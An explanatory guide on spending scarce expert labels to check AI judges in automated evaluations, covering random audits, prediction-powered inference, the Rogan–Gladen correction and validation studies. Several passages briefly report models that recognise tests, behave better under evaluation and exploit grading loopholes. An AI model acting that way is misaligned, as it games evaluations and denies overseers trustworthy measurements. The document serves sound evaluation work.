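# Allocating scarce expert judgment in automated AI evaluation

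## How an automated evaluation works and where experts enter it

An AI evaluation is a test in which an evaluator gives an AI system a set of tasks and scores what it produces. A short program can score tasks that have one right answer. Other tasks, such as summarising a patient's history or planning an experiment, take judgment to score, and evaluators now often leave that to a second AI model, called a judge. Such automated evaluations are "increasingly central" to how organisations measure AI, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). This guide for outside testers comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links the AI institutes of nine countries and the European Union. Judges are fast and cheap, but they make mistakes, so evaluators still need qualified people to check their verdicts. Those people have time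 to check only a small share, so somebody has to choose which verdicts they review.

### From tasks to a decision

Suppose a developer has built a model that answers doctors' questions and is deciding whether to release it. (The example and its figures are fictional.) The developer first decides what the evaluation is for and exactly what it should measure, and then creates the tasks. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with set inputs and criteria for success. In a good task, two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict.

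Next the model attempts the tasks. When the task is a question, each attempt produces only a written answer. An agent, a system that works through many steps using tools such as a browser or a database, produces a transcript, which is the full record of its messages, reasoning, tool calls and their results. An agent's closing message can differ from what it did. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying that it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

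Code can check for the reservation. Anthropic recommends using code wherever it works, a judge where the task needs more flexibility, and people sparingly, as a check on the rest. Code isn't enough for the medical answers, so the developer writes a rubric, a set of criteria for a good answer, and the judge accepts or rejects each answer against it. To find out whether the judge is right, the developer needs to compare its decisions with expert labels, which are qualified people's verdicts on individual outputs. The example treats these labels as the truth, although in practice qualified people disagree with one another.

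The model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 8,000 are correct. The developer doesn't know how many are correct and runs the evaluation to find out. The judge accepts 95% of the correct outputs and 30% of the incorrect ones.

| | Truly correct | Truly incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 7,600 | 600 | 8,200 |
| Judge rejects | 400 | 1,400 | 1,800 |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

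*Agreement* is the share of items on which the judge and the expert label give the same verdict. Here that is 7,600 plus 1,400 out of 10,000, or 90%. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly correct outputs that the judge accepts, here 95%. The *false-accept rate* is the share of truly incorrect outputs that the judge accepts, here 30%. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, call the false-accept rate the false-positive rate, while *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses its complement, specificity, here 70%.

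Agreement is the easiest of these figures to misread. Because 80% of the answers in this set are correct, a judge that accepted every answer unread would agree with the experts 80% of the time and catch no errors. Choi and colleagues give the same warning about judges that accept most answers. Their measurements also suggest that the invented judge is plausible. On MMMU-Pro, a test whose questions combine text and images, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of other models' correct answers and 40% of their incorrect ones, and gave the right verdict 70% of the time.

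After scoring comes aggregation, which turns thousands of verdicts into a number. In the example that number is the share accepted. It follows from a formula that Choi and colleagues set out:

share accepted = sensitivity × share correct + false-accept rate × share incorrect

With the example's figures, 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.82. So the judge reports 82% where the truth is 80%.

The gap is only two points partly by luck, because the 400 wrong rejections cancel most of the 600 wrong acceptances. If the judge had the same error rates on a weaker model that got half its answers right, it would accept 62.5% of that model's answers. A model with 95% correct would score just under 92%. The judge thus raises the scores of weak models, lowers those of very strong ones, and shrinks the differences between them. The 30-point gap between the 50% and 80% models becomes 19.5 points. *How to Correctly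 Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* describes the raw score as a generally biased estimate, and adds that evaluators typically publish it without a confidence interval. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that closed in March 2026, the US standards agency NIST described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

How attempts are aggregated into a score also matters, even with a perfect judge. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts and gets three tries at each task will succeed at least once about 98% of the time and all three times about 42% of the time. Either figure could be the right one to publish, depending on whether users need one good result or a good result every time.

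The last step is deciding whether to release the model, hold it back or add safeguards. If the developer had set its bar at 81%, the model would clear it on the judge's figure but not on the true one. Developers also have to make this decision when the evidence is incomplete. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

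### What an expert label costs

Expert labels for all 10,000 answers would settle the matter, but they are expensive. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) gives a scenario, not measured prices, in which a human judgment costs $5 and an LLM judge's costs a cent or less. Scoring 10,000 prompt-response pairs then costs $50,000 per model iteration with people and at most $100 with the LLM judge. But $5 buys very little of a specialist's time. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists, and its cost model allows five minutes per label, or about $42 at that rate.

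Five minutes is quick for this kind of work. In *CancerGUIDE* (2025), which tests whether models recommend cancer treatments that follow clinical guidelines, 13 oncologists annotated 121 patient notes at $500 an hour, averaging 46.5 minutes per note. That is nearly $390 per note and about $47,000 in total. In Saha and colleagues' scenario, roughly the same amount pays for 10,000 judgments.

Most experts cost less than oncologists but still far more than a model. *Frontier LLM-based agents can overcome the ontology curation bottleneck for natural phenotypes* (2026) estimates the cost of having biologists code the physical traits of organisms for a database. At a deliberately low $100 an hour, one trait costs $7.41 if the curator works from the text alone and $54.35 if the job requires extensive reading. The best models did it for $0.26 to $0.43. These figures come from data annotation rather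 than model evaluation, so they are only a rough guide to the price of similar labour.

A judge reduces this expense but doesn't remove it. Unell and colleagues point out that an evaluator needs expert labels to tell how far to trust a judge, so the original bottleneck returns when the evaluator checks the judge.

Transcripts from agents take even longer to read. For *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, staff at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, examined 6,390 transcripts of agents built on nine models attempting 71 hacking exercises. Many of the transcripts were as long as a novel. At one transcript an hour, a reader would need more than three working years to finish. Money alone may not be enough to hire such readers, because qualified evaluators are in short supply. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* lists qualified examiners among the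 requirements for sound evaluation.

Suppose an expert needs 30 minutes to judge each output from the doctors' model, and the developer can pay for 200 hours. That covers 400 judgments, or 4% of the outputs, and would cost $100,000 at an oncologist's rate. Labeling the whole set would take 5,000 hours and cost $2.5 million.

### Where the 400 judgments can go

One option is a random audit, in which experts review items drawn by chance with known probabilities. Another is to validate the judge, using expert labels to estimate its sensitivity and false-accept rate. The developer could also send the experts doubtful or disputed items, such as answers on which the judge reported low confidence or two judges disagreed. Or it could reserve the experts for high-stakes items, where a wrong verdict would do the most harm, such as those about drug doses for children.

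These uses overlap somewhat, since labels from a random audit also show how the judge performs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to validate judges on a representative sample in any case. But each label takes an expert half an hour, and the best use of that time depends on what the developer wants to learn. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) makes choosing a target the first step in any review of transcripts. A reviewer who wants to predict real-world performance must meet a different burden of proof from one who is looking for dangerous actions.

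If the goal is to measure a rate, such as the share of correct answers, the sample needs to represent the full set of answers, and no single answer matters much.

Experts can also correct individual verdicts, which matters when someone will act on each one, for example when accepted answers go straight into a reference work that doctors consult. For this purpose, half an hour spent confirming a correct verdict changes nothing, because the only gain comes from overturning wrong ones.

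The remaining goal is to discover failures that nobody anticipated, including failures of the evaluation itself. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. A researcher at the company then found several faults in the grading, including that it penalised the answer "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After repairs, and with less restrictive software around the model, the score was 95%. The AI Security Institute's readers found that one agent had refused the task in 10% of its attempts. A pass rate counts those refusals as failures, though they reveal little about what the agent can do. Discovery has probably become more important, since Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

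The goals conflict when the developer has to pick its 400 answers. The table compares three ways to draw the sample, assuming that 50 of the 600 wrongly accepted answers share a fault that nobody has thought of, such as reliance on a withdrawn guideline.

| Experts label 400 outputs drawn at random from | Wrong verdicts they correct, on average | Share they find correct, on average | Chance that they see at least one answer with the hidden fault |
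|---|---|---|---|
| all 10,000 outputs | 40 | 80% | 87% |
| the 1,800 that the judge rejected | 89 | 22% | 0% |
| the 8,200 that the judge accepted | 29 | 93% | 92% |

A sample from the whole set gives the right rate on average, but nine labels in ten only confirm the judge's verdict. A sample from the rejected answers corrects more than twice as many verdicts, but it can't reveal the hidden fault, and its 22% doesn't measure the model's performance by itself. If the developer enters the 89 corrections and recalculates, the score rises from 82% to 82.9%, further from the true 80%, even though every correction was right. This happens because the corrections remove some of the wrong rejections that had been offsetting the wrong acceptances. They leave all 600 wrong acceptances in place, which are probably the worse errors for a model that advises doctors.

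Sampling from the accepted answers gives the best chance of finding the hidden fault, but it corrects the fewest verdicts and, on its own, makes the model look far better than it is.

Choi and colleagues describe a milder version of the problem. An evaluator who mostly audits answers in which the tested model expressed low confidence will under-represent the errors it made with high confidence. They propose sampling at random within each confidence group and weighting each group by its size. This corrects the estimated error rate but doesn't make the same 400 labels equally useful for finding wrong verdicts.

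Even the 87% and 92% in the last column overstate the experts' chances of recognising the hidden fault. A sample of 400 would contain about two of the 50 answers with the fault. If several experts share the work, each may see one at most, mark it incorrect and move on, and nobody will notice that the two errors have a common cause. To recognise a new kind of failure, reviewers need time to write down why an answer is wrong, and someone has to compare their notes.

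## How much a random sample of expert labels can show

The simplest way to use the developer's 400 expert judgments is a random audit, in which experts grade 400 randomly chosen answers and the share they find correct serves as the estimate for all 10,000. The audit doesn't use the judge's verdicts. It is also the baseline for more elaborate methods, because a method that adds those verdicts is worth using only if it gives a better estimate from the same expert labels.

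### The plain audit

If 80% of all the answers are correct, the share correct in a random sample of 400 varies from one sample to the next with a standard error of

√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 400) = 0.02, or 2.0 percentage points.

About 95% of random samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the developer can report a result such as 80%, plus or minus 3.9 points. That margin is too wide to show whether the model meets the 81% release bar. Halving it would take four times as many labels, or 1,600, and 800 hours of expert time. The size of the full set has little effect on the margin, so the same 400 labels would give almost as precise an estimate for a million answers as for 10,000.

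Without the random draw, the labels show very little. Suppose the experts find 320 of 400 answers correct, but nobody knows how those 400 were chosen. The other 9,600 could all be wrong or all be right. By a formula that Choi and colleagues give for this case, the share correct among all 10,000 could be anywhere between 3.2% and 99.2%. Random selection narrows that range to roughly 76% to 84%.

A set of answers can contain failures even if an audit finds none. Suppose the developer is worried about answers that recommend a lethal dose, and the experts find none among the 400. If such answers made up a share p of the set, a random sample of 400 would miss all of them with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.75%. So the developer can rule out rates above 0.75% with 95% confidence, but a rate just below that would still mean about 75 lethal answers in 10,000. Statisticians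 call this the rule of three because the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of labels. To lower the limit to 0.1%, experts would have to label 3,000 answers without finding a failure, which would cost $750,000 at the oncologists' rate.

A random sample can catch errors that nobody has reason to suspect. An expert has the same 4% chance of seeing each of the judge's 600 wrong acceptances, however confident the judge or the model was. This matters because models are often confident when they are wrong. Choi and colleagues had eight models state their confidence in their answers to 1,000 MMMU-Pro questions, and all eight were overconfident on average. Even Claude Sonnet 5 overstated its accuracy by about 10 points, and the least calibrated model overstated its accuracy by almost 60.

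The party being tested can't prepare for a random draw either. If experts read only the answers with low stated confidence, a model that always sounds certain avoids review, whether or not anyone trained it to. If a developer knows in advance which prompts the experts will check, it can polish the answers to those. A random draw prevents both if someone other than the developer controls it and it takes place after the model has produced its answers. It doesn't hide the test itself, so a model that recognises evaluations and behaves better in them will still do so on every answer, audited or not.

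### Adding the judge's verdicts

The plain audit ignores 9,600 verdicts that the judge has already given at almost no cost. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and four co-authors published in *Science* in 2023, makes use of them. Its estimate has two parts:

estimate = share the judge accepts among the unlabelled answers + (share the experts accept − share the judge accepts, both among the labelled answers)

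In the running example, the judge accepts 82% of the unlabelled answers. Among the 400 labelled answers, the judge accepts 328 on average and the experts accept 320, so the bracket is −2 points and the estimate is 80%. The estimate is correct on average even if the judge is very inaccurate, because the bracket measures the judge's average error on a random sample and corrects for it.

Whether it also gains precision depends on the variance, the square of the standard error. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, write it as

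variance = Var(judge's verdict) ÷ N + Var(judge's verdict − expert label) ÷ n

where each verdict counts as 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, N is the number of unlabelled answers and n the number of labelled ones. With 9,600 unlabelled answers the first term is tiny. The second is where the saving comes from. In a plain audit the experts measure a quantity with a variance of 0.16, the correctness of an answer. Now they only have to measure the gap between the judge and themselves, which is zero for nine answers in ten and has a variance of about 0.10. The standard error drops from 2.0 points to 1.6.

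This version trusts the judge fully, and that can backfire. A later refinement multiplies the judge's verdicts by a weight, λ, in both parts of the estimate. At λ = 0 the method reduces to the plain audit, and at λ = 1 it is the version above. The best weight is

λ = Cov(expert label, judge's verdict) ÷ [(1 + n/N) × Var(judge's verdict)]

The covariance here is the share of answers that both accept minus the share expected by chance, or 0.76 − 0.80 × 0.82 = 0.104. The best weight is then about 0.68, and the standard error falls to 1.5 points.

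With the best weight and plenty of unlabelled answers, the variance is the plain audit's variance times (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the expert labels. In the example

ρ² = 0.104² ÷ (0.16 × 0.1476) ≈ 0.46.

To match the precision obtained with the 400 expert labels, a plain audit would need a little over 700. This ratio, called the sample efficiency factor, is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²), or about 1.8.

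ρ² also has a direct reading as a saving. According to Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, it is roughly the share of human labels that the automatic scores make unnecessary. They tested the method on six data sets from machine-translation contests, in which people had scored every translation, so the true difference between any two systems was known. From each set they repeatedly drew between 20 and 200 translations with their human scores and 800 without, and checked whether the resulting 95% intervals contained the truth. Intervals that relied only on GEMBA, a judge built on a language model, were very narrow and contained it about 30% of the time. The prediction-powered intervals did so close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human scores alone.

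The fictional developer would have the same problem. Its judge gives a score of 82% over 10,000 answers, with a standard error of only 0.4 points, so an interval that ignores the judge's mistakes runs from about 81.2% to 82.8% and excludes the true value.

To find out which of two systems is better, evaluators can have people score both on the same inputs or score each on different inputs. Gao and colleagues also compared these methods and found that using different inputs raised the variance of the prediction-powered estimate in all six data sets, by an average of 11% in one and 167% in another. So a developer who wants to know whether a new model beats the old one should usually have experts label both models' answers to the same questions.

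They warn that in simulations with few labels, the standard test based on this method could produce false positives more often than its nominal 5%. A permutation test, which compares the result with what random sign changes in the data would produce, was more reliable but less sensitive. The interval can also be too narrow if an evaluator calculates it from the same labels used to choose λ, a problem they leave open.

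### Why the judge helps less as the model improves

Suppose the developer improves its model until 95% of the answers are correct, and keeps the same judge. Agreement between judge and experts rises from 90% to almost 94%, but ρ² falls to 0.27 and the sample efficiency factor drops from 1.8 to about 1.4. Giving the judge full weight would now make the estimate worse, with a standard error of 1.3 points, against 1.1 for an audit that ignored the judge. With the best weight, about 0.39, the standard error is 0.9 points.

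Dorner and colleagues proved more generally that the sample efficiency factor cannot exceed two if agreement is at least 50% and no higher than the share of the model's answers that are correct. Loosely, a judge that is no more accurate than the model it scores can at best double the value of each expert label. They also proved that, when every answer counts as either right or wrong, no unbiased method using the same random labels and verdicts has a lower variance than prediction-powered inference with the best weight, so a different unbiased method would not get around the limit.

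When a judge makes more mistakes than the model it grades, an answer it rejects is probably correct. The improved model gives 500 wrong answers in 10,000. The judge accepts 150 of these and rejects 350, and it also rejects 475 correct answers, so it makes 625 mistakes to the model's 500. Both totals include the 150 wrong answers that the judge accepted. Subtracting them leaves 475 wrong rejections and 350 right ones. The same subtraction works for any judge that errs more often than the model.

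The rest is a little algebra. For yes-or-no verdicts, ρ² is the product of two differences:

- the share of wrong answers among those the judge rejects, minus the share among those it accepts
- the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, minus the share of correct answers that it rejects

If at least half the rejections are mistaken, the first difference is at most one half. The second is at most one, so their product, ρ², is at most one half and the factor is at most two. For the improved model, ρ² is 0.41 × 0.65, or about 0.27.

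The limit is higher when the judge is more accurate than the model. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the factor can reach 2 ÷ ε. The original model got 2,000 answers wrong and the judge made 1,000 mistakes, so the limit there was four. The theorem gives only an upper limit, and the actual factor was 1.8.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the factor also mostly stayed below two. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, in which experts choose the better of two chatbot replies. On MMLU the factor was below two, often well below, except when the strongest models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, which was far weaker. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge, it came close to two for some models without reaching it. The factor was higher when the judge gave a probability instead of a plain yes or no. With Llama 3.1 405B judging this way, it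 slightly exceeded two for a model five points less accurate than the judge, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5. All of these models are long out of date, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it scores, so it still applies when a developer tests its newest model with an older judge.

Dorner and colleagues name several ways around this limit, which concerns tasks where judging is about as hard as doing. Where judging is much easier, or where there is enough data to train a specialised judge, a weaker model can judge answers more accurately than a stronger model produces them. The doctors' model might be such a case if experts wrote a detailed rubric, since checking an answer against a list of required points takes less medical knowledge than composing it. Many organisations also deploy cheap models that are well below the frontier, and a strong judge can save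 more expert labels on those. Stratified sampling, which draws separately from different groups of answers, might also help, because the judge may be more accurate than the model within some groups even if it isn't overall. In Dorner and colleagues' tests, though, adding the judge to a stratified sample of a frontier model's answers rarely more than doubled the sample's efficiency.

### Correcting for the judge's error rates

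A different correction is older. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed how to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and evaluators now apply their formula to judges. It reverses the relation between the judge's score and the true one:

share correct = (share accepted − false-accept rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-accept rate)

For the original model, (0.82 − 0.30) ÷ (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.80. This answer is exact if the developer knows the two error rates, but the developer has to estimate them from expert labels, and the division magnifies any error in those estimates. With 400 random labels, the standard error is about 2.3 points, which is larger than it would have been if the developer had used the expert labels alone, without the judge.

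| Method, with 400 random expert labels | Standard error when 80% of answers are correct | Standard error when 95% are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random audit | 2.0 points | 1.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2.3 points | 1.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 1.5 points | 0.9 points |

The Rogan–Gladen formula wastes information because it uses the labels only to estimate how often the judge errs on correct and incorrect answers. About 320 of the 400 labelled answers are correct, and that fraction is itself a good estimate of the overall share correct, but the formula doesn't use it.

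Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a higher variance than prediction-powered inference, even at full weight, unless the judge is perfect. They then tried both on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' replies. They treated a random tenth of the votes, 41 to 49 per comparison, as expert labels. The Rogan–Gladen intervals for a model's win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, too wide to be useful. With the best weight, the prediction-powered intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. By the usual formula, a plain audit of as many votes would have given a width of about 0.23 to 0.26, so the judges, which were weak in this test, seem to have added nothing.

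The difference between the two methods affects how to interpret Choi and colleagues' most discouraging result. They had eight models judge one another's answers, in 56 pairings, and tested whether each judge would reduce the number of expert labels needed compared with a plain random audit. Only six pairings did so on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and none did on MMMU-Pro. In the best pairing, GPT-5.5 judged Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and the plain audit would have needed 1.45 times as many labels as the method using the judge. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, its verdicts were right 84% of the time, yet using the judge required four times as many labels as the plain audit.

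But Choi and colleagues tested the Rogan–Gladen correction. In large samples, prediction-powered inference with the best weight would do at least as well as a plain audit for all 56 pairings, so "6 of 56" reflects this correction method more than the value of judges. However, the figure favors judges by assuming that the evaluator can choose how many correct and how many incorrect answers to label, without paying experts to find out which are which. The cost of running the judge mattered little for the six successful pairings. Using the judge saved money once an expert label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55, far less than a label costs in the doctors' example.

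*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also compares the Rogan–Gladen route with human labels alone. Its formula implies that, for a judge equally good at recognising correct and incorrect answers, the correction can't beat human labels alone unless the judge is right at least 85% of the time. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier task for the judge.

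*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* nevertheless recommends the older Rogan–Gladen formula, because it can stay correct when the tested model's accuracy changes. Suppose the developer labelled 400 answers from an early model and wants to reuse those labels for the new one. The early model got 50% of the answers right, but the judge accepted 62.5%. Prediction-powered inference would therefore subtract 12.5 points from the judge's 82% acceptance rate for the new model and report 69.5%, which is 10.5 points too low. The Rogan–Gladen formula needs only the judge's two error rates from those labels, and if these haven't changed it gives the correct 80%.

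That condition may not hold, because a better model probably makes subtler mistakes. A judge that caught 70% of the early model's errors may catch fewer of the new one's. Fresh random labels avoid this problem, which is a good reason to collect some for each new model even when old labels are available.

### How many labels to buy

So far the number of labels has been fixed. A developer can also start from the precision it wants and work out how many labels it needs, and Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for this. Let n* be the number of labels that a plain audit would need, N the total number of outputs that the judge scores, and π the share of them that experts label. The two designs are equally precise when

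1 ÷ n* = (1 ÷ N) × [1 + ((1 − π) ÷ π) × (1 − ρ²)].

The "1" in the square brackets stands for the uncertainty that would remain if experts labelled all N outputs. The rest is the price of labelling only some, and it shrinks as the judge gets better at predicting the experts. Solving for the number of expert labels, n = πN, gives

n = N × (1 − ρ²) ÷ (N ÷ n* − ρ²).

In Kim's example, a study needs the precision that 200 human ratings alone would give, and ρ² is 0.70. If the judge scores 2,000 outputs, 65 human ratings are enough. If the study collects 100 human ratings, the judge needs to score only 400 outputs.

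Running the judge on more outputs reduces the number of expert labels needed, but never below n* × (1 − ρ²), which is 60 in this case. How much the extra verdicts help depends on the judge. For a target of 100 labels, doubling the judge's verdicts from 200 to 400 cuts the expert labels needed from 33 to 25 when ρ² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 when ρ² is 0.1.

For the doctors' model, the formula gives 221 labels as the equivalent of a plain audit of 400. Scoring more than the existing 10,000 answers would be pointless, because the number of labels needed can't fall below 217. Using 221 labels instead of 400 would save about 90 hours of expert time, or $45,000 at the oncologists' rate.

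The weak point is that the developer has to know ρ² before it buys the labels. Kim takes it from a pilot study. If the developer used the old value of 0.46 for the improved model, it would buy 221 labels instead of the 297 it needed, and its result would be less precise than planned. A pilot study also uses labels, and a small one gives a poor estimate of the correlation.

### Sampling some groups more heavily than others

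When an evaluator samples each group, or stratum, separately and weights the results by group size, the overall estimate is right on average however the labels are divided among the groups. The division does affect how precise the estimate is.

Evaluators commonly use one of three rules to divide labels among strata. Equal allocation gives every stratum the same number of labels. Proportional allocation divides them in proportion to each stratum's share of the outputs. Neyman allocation considers both a stratum's size and how mixed its answers are, so a stratum with many right and many wrong answers gets more labels than one of the same size where nearly all are alike. It gives the lowest variance, but the evaluator has to know or guess beforehand how mixed each stratum is.

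Choi and colleagues compared equal, proportional and Neyman allocation on GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions. The model answered 80.5% of them correctly. They sorted the answers into strata by the model's stated confidence, drew 200 labels, and repeated the draw 5,000 times. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points with equal allocation, 2.46 with proportional and 2.41 with Neyman. Without strata, it would have been about 2.8.

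Equal allocation did so badly because the bands were very uneven in size. It put many of the labels on bands that held few answers and left too few for the bands that held most of them. Proportional allocation needed only the size of each band, and came within 0.05 points of a Neyman allocation that used the true variances, which no real evaluator would have. The stated confidence helped because answers in different bands had different chances of being correct, and it didn't have to be accurate to help.

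The judge's verdict can also define the strata. Suppose the developer samples each stratum in proportion to its size, drawing 328 of its 400 answers from the 8,200 that the judge accepted and 72 from the 1,800 that it rejected. The standard error is 1.5 points, the same as with prediction-powered inference at the best weight, because the two methods in effect use the same information. Neyman allocation would move about 32 labels from the accepted answers to the rejected ones, where expert labels vary more, but would reduce the standard error by only 0.03 points. An even split would raise it to 1.6 points.

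Kim reaches a similar conclusion about the size of the gain. In one example, the judge predicts human ratings well for half of 1,000 outputs (ρ² of 0.8) and poorly for the other half (0.3), and the target is again the precision of 200 ratings. The best design needs 94 human ratings, 33 from the first half and 61 from the second. Sampling both halves at the same rate would need about 101. A deliberately poor design, which spends most of its ratings where the judge is already reliable, meets the target with 195, 150 from the first half and 45 from the second. Across the cases Kim examined, the best allocation saved at most 12.9% of the ratings compared with a single sampling rate, and barely more than 2% when the judge's quality differed only moderately between the strata.

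Rare failures are the main exception. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000, and the judge rejects 70% of the dangerous answers and 5% of the others. Almost everything it rejects is harmless, so ρ² is below 0.01 and prediction-powered inference saves almost no labels. But the rejected answers, about 5% of the set, include 70% of the dangerous ones. Neyman allocation would assign about a quarter of the labels to them and cut the variance of the estimated rate nearly in half. The estimate would still be rough, because 400 labels would find only one or two dangerous answers, compared with an average of 0.4 in a plain random sample.

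### A test on 37 annotation tasks

The formulas describe large samples and well-behaved data. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how such methods perform in practice, in a field close to AI evaluation. They took 37 text-labelling tasks from 21 published social-science data sets and had 18 language models redo the labelling. Then they tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, once with the human labels and once with the models' labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one reached with the full set of human labels. The models, which include GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, are now old, so their error rates are probably higher than those of current models.

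Baumann and colleagues compared three ways to choose which texts people should label:

- Random sampling gives every text the same chance.
- Low-confidence sampling takes the texts on which the model reports the least confidence.
- Active sampling trains a second, simpler model to predict where the language model errs, then samples texts in proportion to the predicted error, with 10% of the draw left to pure chance.

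The choice made little difference. How the researchers used the labels mattered much more. When they used human labels where they had them and the model's labels everywhere else, they found effects in 30% to 38% of the cases where none existed, compared with a nominal rate of 5%. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate was around 10%. A correction that accounts for how the texts were sampled brought the rate down to the nominal 5% with as few as 100 human labels.

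The corrections made researchers miss real effects more often, by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture. Averaged over both kinds of error, 1,000 random human labels used alone led to a wrong conclusion about 20% of the time, less often than any method that involved a model. Models used alone led to a wrong conclusion 31% to 50% of the time, depending on the model.

This is compatible with the proof that a judge at the best weight never makes an estimate worse, because the proof assumes that the evaluator knows the best weight. In practice, the evaluator estimates it from the same few labels, and Choi and colleagues point to earlier work in which estimating the weight alone added substantial uncertainty. Testing for differences between groups with a judge is also harder than estimating a single overall score, because the judge's errors may be more common in one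 group than in the other. The formulas should be a fairly good guide for the doctors' model, where there is one score to estimate and 400 labels, but with 30 or 40 labels the plain audit is safer.

A rule that always picks the least confident items also can't yield a rate, because no weighting can make up for answers that had no chance of being drawn. Active sampling avoids this by leaving part of the draw to chance and recording each item's probability of being drawn. Evaluators may also want to choose each item based on the labels they already have. Most work on prediction-powered evaluation assumes a sampling plan fixed in advance, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), but newer versions of the method allow the plan to change as labels come in.

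## Testing whether an automated judge can be trusted

Prediction-powered inference gives a sound average even when the judge is poor, but it doesn't make individual verdicts more accurate. A developer that wants to act on those verdicts, or to use the judge on answers that no expert will label, has to know how often the judge errs and in which direction. To find out, it runs a validation study, in which experts label a sample of outputs and the developer compares their labels with the judge's verdicts.

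### Designing the study

The developer starts by defining the construct, the exact quality the judge should measure. "Correct" could mean that an answer follows current guidelines or that it contains nothing that could harm a patient, and some answers meet one standard but not the other.

Evaluators also have to decide which of the judge's outputs to validate. Suppose the judge checks ten required points in each answer and is right about each point 95% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it gets all ten right in only about 60% of answers. For this reason, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) validates the final labels that enter its published metrics, not the smaller decisions behind them.

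Next the developer draws a random sample of the outputs that the judge will score in practice. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to classify 32,340 replies from 14 models to users who had challenged their answers. One expert labelled a stratified random sample of 320 replies, spread across models, tasks, subjects and kinds of challenge. A second expert labelled 100 of these without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. An expert who knows the judge's verdict may lean towards it, which would make the judge look better than it is.

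The reference labels should also all come from people, but cost makes that hard. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a test of code quality in which senior engineers scored 15 of 54 software directories and a model tuned to match their scores labelled the other 39. Wahi acknowledges that for those 39, the comparison measures how well one model agrees with another.

With the labels in hand, the developer estimates the judge's two error rates separately. A random sample of 400 contains about 320 correct outputs, enough to measure a sensitivity of 95% with a standard error of 1.2 points. But it contains only about 80 incorrect ones, so the standard error of a 30% false-accept rate is

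√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 80) ≈ 0.051, or about 5 points.

The 95% interval is 20% to 40%, so the judge could be accepting as few as one in five wrong answers or as many as two in five. As with the plain audit, halving the interval's width would take four times as many labels.

Before the labels arrive, the developer should fix an acceptance rule based on the interval. For example, it might use the judge only if the upper end of the interval for the false-accept rate is below 40%. With 80 incorrect outputs, a judge whose true rate is 20% would pass about 98% of the time, and one whose true rate is 40% would pass about 3% of the time. The fictional judge, at 30%, would pass a little less than half the time. A developer willing to use such a judge needs more labels or a looser rule.

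Finally, the developer needs to hold back some labels while improving the judge's prompt. Suppose the developer tries 20 versions of the prompt on the same 80 incorrect outputs, and each version would wrongly accept 30% of such outputs on average. If the versions' errors were independent, the best one would show a rate of about 20% by luck. Real versions share many errors, so the effect is probably smaller, but only a test set that wasn't used to choose the prompt gives an unbiased estimate. Labelled examples included in the prompt also count as tuning data.

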